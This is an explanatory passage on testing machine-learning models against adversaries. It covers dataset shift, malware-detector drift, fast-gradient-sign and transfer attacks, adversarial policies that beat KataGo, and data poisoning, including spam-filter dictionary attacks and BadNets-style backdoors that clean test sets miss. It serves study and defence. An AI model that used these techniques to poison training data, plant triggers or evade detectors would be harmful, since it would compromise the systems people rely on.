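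McDaniel, Papernot and Celik (2016) argue in *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that this makes accuracy the wrong measure for security, because accuracy describes a system's average performance and a security evaluation is about its worst-case performance. In their illustration, a model classifies every training sample correctly, but its boundary between the two classes differs from the true boundary where there are no samples. Adversaries move their inputs into the region between the two boundaries. Spammers do this without any mathematics. They vary the typography, vocabulary, addresses and domains of their emails, test them against the filter, and send the versions that get through.

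In symbols, a user without an adversary cares about E[ℓ(h(x), y)] over D. A user with one cares about

max ℓ(h(x), y) over all x in A,

where A is now the set of inputs that the adversary can produce. If A contained every possible input, the maximum would be 1 for any classifier that makes even one mistake. So worst-case performance becomes informative only once a threat model limits A.

Papernot and colleagues also argue that accuracy and resistance to attack don't really conflict, because nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input. This is true of accuracy over all inputs, but a test measures accuracy over D, and the filter that ignores wrong stated lengths shows how much these two accuracies can differ.

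### When the inputs change and nobody is attacking

Recht and colleagues tried to test image classifiers on new images from the same distribution as the original test images. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a named object. This gave them 10,000 new images. They also collected 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images.

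Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the loss L_S on the old test and the loss L_S′ on the new one:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The term L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for ImageNet. L_S − L_D is the effect of years of tuning models to the old test. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If tuning were to blame, we would expect the newest models to have lost the most. That leaves L_D − L_D′, a difference between the two distributions, as the leading explanation. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their experiment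 could not detect.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that accuracy depended heavily on how many workers had picked each image as an example of its class. The paper describes three versions of a new ImageNet test, all with correct labels. When an average of 93% of workers had picked each image, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73%, the closest to the original test's 71%, they scored 11.8 points lower. So it is hard to say what "the same distribution" means for photographs, let alone to sample from it again. The original test was still a good guide to which model was better, but not to how accurate any of them would be on new photographs.

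### Malware over time

Malware detectors face larger changes. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

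F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pendlebury and colleagues tested two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 to 2016. When they mixed the three years and split the apps at random into training and test sets, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set. A deployed detector must also classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

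Testing in time order also changed how the detectors compared. A third detector, based on deep learning, did about as well as DREBIN on the random split. Over the two later years it did better overall, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, repeated this kind of test with over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to test on apps from nearly the same period. The table gives average error rates for one of the detectors, LightGBM. The accuracy column is calculated from those rates, assuming that 10% of apps are malicious.

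| Test period | Malware missed | Clean apps flagged | Accuracy at 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.4% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 93.3% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 92.4% |

The detector went from missing one malicious app in sixty to missing almost two in three, but its accuracy would have dropped by only five points.

The decline is not steady, and results vary a lot between years. In newer tests by Kamol and colleagues, who trained only on data from 2013, LightGBM's F1 on static features fell from 91.6% in 2014 to 40.3% in 2016–17 and 35.7% in 2018–25, but some other detectors did better in 2018–25 than in 2016–17. Retraining with 400 newly labelled apps a month helped, and one method had an F1 of 87.0% in 2016–17 and 70.5% in 2018–25, though another fell to 20.6% in 2018–25. Their labels come from antivirus products and may contain errors,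 and their collection has a larger share of malware than some real settings.

Other detectors decay more slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) measured a fall in F1 from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months for a detector called EMBER. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a detector that held its detection rate for nine months without retraining, although its underlying language models may have been trained on the test samples or reports about them. With the same thresholds, it missed about half the malware from a different collection. We therefore can't infer a standard rate of decay from the Android results, and a vendor would have to measure the rate for its own detector. Random splits of old data can't provide that measurement because, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, a single snapshot cannot show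 drift however one splits it.

Haque and colleagues attribute the drift partly to Android updates and changes in how developers write apps, but most significantly to malware authors who adapt. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that these authors often submit early versions to public detection tools and revise them until nothing detects them. We can't tell from the yearly error rates how much of the drift is natural and how much comes from malware authors adapting, because detectors would miss more malware either way.

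A defence against natural drift may do little against attacks, and vice versa. In a three-year evaluation of malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that regular retraining on newly labelled files gave the best performance on ordinary files, but an attacker with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded about 98% of the time. Training on attacks brought the attacker's success close to zero but gave only minor protection against drift. Recht and colleagues found a similar result for one CIFAR-10 model, which others had trained to resist small malicious changes to pixels. It lost about as much accuracy on the new images as expected from its original score.

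### Correcting for a shift

An evaluator who knows how D′ differs from D can sometimes correct the test score without collecting new files. She gives each test file the weight

w(x, y) = D′(x, y) / D(x, y),

which is how much more common such a file is in use than in the test. Weighting turns an average over D into an average over D′, so E[w ℓ] over D equals E[ℓ] over D′.

Suppose 1% of customers' files are malicious, compared with 10% in the test, and the files within each class are otherwise the same. Malicious files get a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and clean files 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The corrected accuracy is (950 × 0.1 + 8,910 × 1.1) / 10,000 = 98.96%. Despite this high accuracy, the filter blocks 99 clean files and 95 malicious ones in the weighted counts, so 51% of its alarms are false, compared with 9% in the original test.

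Pendlebury and colleagues show how much the mix of malicious and benign apps can matter. They trained MaMaDroid on a set with 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every app would get 0.95 on the same test.

Reweighting works only if D gives some probability to every kind of file that occurs in use. It also requires many more files if some weights are large, because Hoeffding's margin is multiplied by the largest weight. If the largest weight is 100, the evaluator needs 10,000 times as many files for the same margin.

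None of this works if D′ depends on the model. Papernot and colleagues describe a game in which the defender publishes a classifier h, and the adversary then picks the modification Δ that serves him best after counting its cost. The defender's expected loss is

E[ℓ(h(Δ(x)), y)] over D,

and Δ can change whenever h does. Suppose malware authors disguise their files with one of two packers, programs that compress or encrypt code until it runs. Half the malicious test files use packer A and half use packer B. The filter catches 99% of the A files and 60% of the B files, or 79.5% overall. The authors notice and all switch to B. An evaluator who learns this can give the A files a weight of 0 and the B files a weight of 2, and she correctly reports a detection rate of 60%.

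The vendor retrains the filter, which then catches 99% of B files but only 70% of A files. If the test keeps the same weights on A and B files, the new filter scores 99%. But the attackers can go back to A files, and the filter's accuracy in use then falls to 70%. The weights were correct for the old filter but became wrong because the vendor retrained the filter in response to them.

The evaluator could instead report each filter's lower detection rate across the two packers, which is 60% for the old filter and 70% for the new one. Attackers can't push detection below that rate by changing how often they use each packer. They can still write a third packer, whose files have zero probability under D. Reweighting the test results can't account for those files, because the test doesn't include any of them.

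## How can chosen inputs defeat a model that scores well on its test?

An attacker who can edit his file before submitting it needs the filter to be wrong about only one of the versions he can produce. Test accuracy does not show how close a model's errors are to the inputs it gets right.

Let B(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can turn x into, including x itself. The adversarial risk of a model h is its expected worst-case loss:

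r_adv(h) = E[max ℓ(h(x′), y) over x′ in B(x)], with (x, y) from D.

The ordinary expected loss r(h) uses only the original input x, so r_adv(h) is never smaller than r(h). The gap between them is the probability of drawing an input that the model gets right but that the attacker can change to make the model wrong.

Suppose malware authors could pad each of the 950 malicious files that the filter caught until the filter passed it, and nobody altered the clean files. The filter would then be wrong about 50 + 950 + 90 = 1,090 files, which gives an adversarial risk of 10.9%. Its ordinary error rate on the original 10,000 files would still be 1.4%.

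### The change must not alter the true class

The formula compares the model's answer on x′ with y, the label of the original x. This makes sense only if every input in B(x) still belongs to class y. If the malware author deletes the malicious code from his file, "clean" is the correct answer, but the formula would count it as an error.

For malware, an evaluator can check this by running the altered file. For photographs, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε and assume that a person would see the same object. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this assumption by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 256 levels of brightness per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier's answer should not depend on differences that small.

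If ε is too large, no model can meet the formula's requirement. Suppose two photographs from different classes differ by less than 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so any answer the model gives there counts as an error for at least one of the two. Whether resisting attacks must reduce accuracy depends heavily on whether real data contains such pairs.

### Ten thousand small changes

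A greyscale photograph of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, each a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which few people would notice.

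Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

The score falls from 0.5 to zero only if at least 7,500 of the 10,000 changes go in the harmful direction. If the changes are random, the chance of that is below one in 10^542, by Hoeffding's inequality. An engineer who tested the classifier with random noise would therefore almost certainly find nothing wrong, even if she repeated the test millions of times.

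An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the score moves by

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign. No pixel has changed by more than it did in the noise test.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, with n features and weights of average size m, the matched attack moves the score by εmn. Random changes move it by an amount that grows only with √n. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the matched attack would have moved the score by 0.01, too little to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples seem strange partly because people live in three dimensions and are not used to hundreds of small effects adding up.

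### The fast gradient sign method

In a neural network, the effect of each pixel depends on the others, so no single list of weights links pixels to the answer. But near an image x, the gradient of the loss J(θ, x, y) with respect to the pixels serves much the same purpose. It gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute how the loss depends on the parameters θ, can also compute this gradient.

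The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the sign of each entry in this gradient and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The limit is on the largest change to any single pixel, which is called the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm, of the change. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker may as well change each one by the full ε, even where the gradient is small. For a two-class linear model, this is exactly the matched attack, and no other change within the limit does more damage. For a network it is an approximation, since the gradient can change as the input changes. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

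The early results are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks were small and had not been trained to resist attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. A small neural network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These attacks used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The changes were visible, but the digits remained legible because almost every pixel in MNIST is close to pure black or pure white. For a photograph from ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change a much larger network's answer.

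The same experiments support the calculation about noise. Adding random noise to the training images barely helped, and networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks during training and teaches the model the correct labels for them, cut the error rate to 17.9%. That figure covers only the fast gradient sign method, so a stronger attack could cause more errors.

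### Attacking a model through a substitute

Only someone who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient. An attacker without them can train a substitute model on the target's outputs for inputs he chooses. He then uses the substitute's gradient to build adversarial examples and submits them to the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another.

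The stop-sign classifier shows why a substitute need not be a close copy of the target. Suppose the substitute's weight has the same sign as the target's for 80% of the pixels. An attack designed for the substitute then moves 8,000 pixels in the direction that lowers the target's score and 2,000 in the direction that raises it. The score falls by (8,000 − 2,000) × 0.0001 = 0.6, which is still enough to flip the answer.

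In an experiment with twelve networks that voted together on MNIST digits, attacks aimed at all twelve raised the group's error rate to 91.1%, and attacks aimed at just one member raised it to 87.9%. Different types of model also often make the same mistake. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as evidence that both had learned something close to the same linear function.

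Transfer makes it risky to rely on keeping the parameters secret. However, these models are small and share their training data, and an attacker who has to guess a target's design and data should expect to succeed less often.

### Why are there errors so close to correct answers?

Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in 2013, when they showed that networks with excellent test scores could fail on images that looked identical to ones they got right. Researchers first speculated that the causes were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If so, errors would occur in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, and two separately trained models would be unlikely to have pockets in the same places.

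Goodfellow and colleagues argue instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. If this explanation is right, errors should fill broad regions, a single step in the right direction should find them with little computation, and similar models should share them. The 2014 experiments supported all three predictions. The explanation also implies that very nonlinear models should resist attack. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

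*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces, so researchers can count how many pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its attacked version would lie in the same piece. The paper reports that they lie in different pieces and that the network is significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. That seems right about strict linearity, but a looser version of the explanation may survive, because small changes can add up across many pieces if the slopes point in roughly the same direction.

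*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2019) offer a different explanation, based on the geometric fact that in many dimensions even a small set can lie close to almost everything. In the simplest case to calculate, each of 10,000 features follows an independent standard bell curve, and two random inputs are typically about 141 units apart. If a model is wrong about 1.4% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.2 units of an error, whatever the shape of the region where it fails. If the error rate falls by a factor of 14,000, to one input in a million, the bound on that distance only about doubles, to about 4.8 units.

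This explanation implies that every imperfect classifier is vulnerable, including a person. People do make mistakes on ordinary photographs, but imperceptible changes don't seem to fool them as the calculation would suggest. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the data is spread out, and photographs are probably concentrated in a small part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for such data. The geometry also does not explain transfer, since two models could each have errors near every input without having the same errors.

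Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that models rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they altered images to make a model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and labelled each image with that answer. They then trained a new model on these images. Although every label would look wrong to a person, the new model did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained something useful for recognising real cats.

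This explanation predicts transfer, because models trained on similar data will find the same useful patterns. It cannot account for all adversarial examples, though. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran built some that were designed not to transfer, and a new model trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives another possible explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal signals have dimensions, so the features overlap.

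The explanations based on linearity and fragile patterns are fairly compatible. Training gives weight to fragile patterns because they are useful, and linearity lets the effects of an attack's many small changes add up.

### Must resistance to attack cost accuracy?

If fragile patterns are useful, a model that ignores them should be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result informally: a classifier can reach high accuracy by combining many weakly correlated features, but a classifier that resists attack must ignore them.

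In a numerical example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and no attacker can change it. There are also 10,000 independent weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but a classifier that averages all of them is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, the means become −0.03y and the same classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

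No classifier using these features can be highly accurate both with and without an attacker. Inputs where the strong feature indicates −1 and the weak ones indicate +1 can arise in two ways. They occur naturally when y is +1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of positive examples. They also occur when y is −1 and someone has attacked the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must treat them alike. By symmetry, the same holds with the signs reversed. To be 99% accurate without an attacker, the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of the natural cases. It is then right on at most a fifth of the attacked ones, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

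No amount of data or computing power changes this. Papernot and colleagues' point about perfect classifiers does not apply here, because the same input can belong to either class, so no classifier can be perfect. The example also may not meet the requirement that an attack leave the true class unchanged, because after the attack the 10,000 weak features are exactly what one would expect from the other class, and only the strong feature still supports the original label.

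Papernot and colleagues trace the conflict to models that are too simple for the task. Their first theorem gave a lower bound of r_D(h*) + qα for a given family of functions, or 6.4% in the earlier example. A second theorem considers a richer family, containing all the old functions and some better ones, that lowers the best achievable loss by at least β. Some function in the richer family then has a loss below

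r_D(h*) + qα − β.

If β were 3 points, this would be 3.4%. The definition of "richer" is too strong to hold literally, since it requires an improvement of β on every distribution, including those where the old family already makes no mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the attacker keeps using an attack designed for the old family. If the attacker finds an equally effective attack on the new family, the original lower bound applies again. Papernot and colleagues add that richer models need more data, so an engineer with a fixed dataset may face a trade-off in practice even if none exists in principle.

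Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images overlap as Tsipras and colleagues' example requires. They measured the distances between images from different classes in several standard collections and found them well over twice ε, the largest change that researchers usually allow attackers. If this holds for all images of those classes, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. One such classifier gives every input the label of the nearest genuine image. Every dog image is more than 2ε from any cat image, so a cat image changed by at most ε is still closer to the original cat than to any dog, and the classifier still labels it "cat".

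This proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to find one, since nobody has a list of all genuine images with their labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy comes from current training methods. They measured only the images in the collections, so other pairs of images could be closer together. But their conclusion fits with the views of Papernot and colleagues and of Nakkiran. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran as blaming a class of models that is not complex enough.

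In one early case, training against attacks improved ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues' enlarged MNIST network had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% with it. MNIST is an easy task, and the attacks may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting.

Recent theory has not settled on one answer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for one simplified type of model and data, that adversarial training with unlimited data lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount in some cases and not at all in others. Whether there must be a trade-off probably depends on whether the attacker can make an example of one class look like a natural example of another, which depends on the data and on the size of the changes allowed. For photographs and very small changes, the evidence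 seems to favour Yang and colleagues, although training methods cannot yet avoid the trade-off, so it still affects anyone building a classifier today.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go avoids several of these difficulties. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack changed the true answer. The attacker can only make legal moves, so there is no need for an artificial limit on the size of the changes. The game is also adversarial by nature. Tseng, McLean and colleagues argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that there is no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance in such a game.

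KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. In idealised form, such self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

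In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first version exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

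Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version and produced a more serious attack. The new program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Even with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

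The attacking program loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating of playing strength can describe these results.

The attack also transferred weakly to two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, had much more success with the attack. After studying the attacker's games, he won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

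### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the protected networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

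Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might evaluate the safety of stones with a local method that fails on large rings.

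| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
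| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack is new. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks are variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer also describes two of them as variations on the ring and doubts that the particular variant matters much. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to defend against the ones it had trained on, but not reliably against others.

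The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell almost to zero at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough variety might eventually work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

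The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions an attacker would aim for, because nothing in training leads either side to create them.

These 2024 measurements appear to be the latest published tests of the attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. He had asked for the head start because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. A month later, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a claim by Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles,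 that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. He made the claim in a livestream and did not test it under controlled conditions, but it matches what Wang and colleagues' expert had done to an earlier KataGo. If it is true of current programs, a person who knows which bad moves to play can give nine stones to programs that the world's best player needs two stones to compete with in normal play.

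## How can corrupted training data pass the test unnoticed?

The attackers who beat KataGo had to search for weaknesses left by its training. Someone who can add or change training examples can create a weakness of their choosing, and researchers call doing this poisoning. A test on clean data will usually reveal a poisoned model that gets many ordinary inputs wrong, but it will usually give a normal score to one that fails only on inputs the attacker has picked.

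### A limit on overall error

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much corruption any learning algorithm can withstand. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise an adversary supplies it, and he can choose any input and any label. He knows the right answers, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the algorithm. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless

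β < ε / (1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, β must be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. More data or computing power would not help.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose 10% of all files use a certain installer, and these files are either all malicious or all clean, but the vendor doesn't know which. The vendor collects 10,000 genuine training files and 1,000 from an adversary. About 1,000 of the genuine files use the installer, and their labels are correct. The adversary's files all use it too, but have the opposite label. The vendor now has about 1,000 installer files labelled "malicious" and 1,000 labelled "clean", and would have the same collection whether such files were really malicious or clean. Whichever label the filter learns for them, it will be wrong about 10% of all files in one of the two cases.

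Random errors in training data do much less harm than errors an attacker chooses. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy even when almost half the labels are flipped at random. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels to degrade one common type of classifier when picking them at random, but about 30% when starting with the examples the model was most confident about.

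The limit is fairly close to what a learner can achieve. Kearns and Li show that, for many families of functions, a learner can keep its error below ε if β is under ε/4. It does this by choosing the function that disagrees with the fewest training examples, though finding that function may take impractically long.

However, the guarantee covers only average error, which rare inputs hardly affect. A filter that misses fewer than 1% of malicious files could still let through every copy of one program, if that program makes up less than 1% of malware. An attacker who only cares about that program can corrupt far less than 9% of the data.

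### Poisoning a spam filter

A test can detect the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which makes the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) assumed that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that every attack email enters the training set labelled "spam". This label is correct, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

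SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how many spam and legitimate emails contain it:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a rare word that appears in 1 spam email and 9 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.10. After 100 attack emails that all contain the word, the score is

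(5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,100 × 9) ≈ 0.92.

A common word that appears in 100 spam emails and 900 legitimate ones also starts with a score of 0.10, but the same attack raises its score only to 0.18. (This calculation leaves out a slight adjustment that SpamBayes makes to the scores of rare words.) The filter judges a message only by the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, so a few dozen rare words can decide the outcome.

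Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They then added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet discussions. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was much larger by word count, because each attack email was so long. At 2% of the total, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

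Kearns and Li's theorem describes the best that any learner could do, and when 1% of the training data is corrupted, it does not rule out an error of little more than 1%. SpamBayes did much worse because it scores each word separately.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack in 2010 on smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails, again with 1% contamination. They also simulated an attacker who could include every possible word.

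| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 100% |

Anyone who tested these filters on clean mail and checked the results for legitimate mail separately would notice the damage. The filters caught more spam after the attack than before.

Barreno and colleagues used this kind of test as a defence. Before accepting a new email for training, their system trained small filters with and without it and compared them on a quiz set of emails with known labels. If the new email made the results much worse, the system rejected it. This removed every dictionary email, and the filter again labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly. The defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower. It might also reject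 a new kind of spam.

The defence worked much less well against a "focused" attack, which tries to block one future message. For example, a contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a competitor's bid might send the customer spam containing the competitor's name, its products and other words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker guessed half the words in the target message, the filter failed to label that message legitimate 94% of the time without the defence and 81% of the time with it. Even when the attacker guessed every word, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack emails.

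The dictionary attack affects how the filter classifies almost all legitimate mail, so almost any quiz set will reveal it. The focused attack affects only one message and others that resemble it, and the quiz set probably contains none of them. An ordinary test set can miss the focused attack for the same reason.

### Backdoors

A focused attacker has to predict what his target will contain, while a backdoor attacker chooses a signal, called the trigger, that he can later add to any input.

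In the influential paper *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned the training data of a traffic-sign classifier with pictures of stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network learned to recognise ordinary signs, but also to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed about the same, because the poisoned pictures did not conflict with what it had learned about signs without stickers.

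With a backdoor, the attacker can pick almost any pattern in advance, because training makes the model respond to it. To make the stickers used in an adversarial example, he has to find a pattern that happens to fool the finished model.

How likely is a test to reveal a backdoor? If the trigger occurs by chance in one input in a million, the probability that a test of 10,000 inputs contains at least one is

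1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Even if one trigger appeared in the test set, the tester would see 141 errors instead of 140, and accuracy would drop by a hundredth of a percentage point. She would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, it will practically never occur by chance. A tester who knew the string could confirm the backdoor with a handful of inputs, so her difficulty is mainly that she doesn't know which inputs to try.

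### 250 documents

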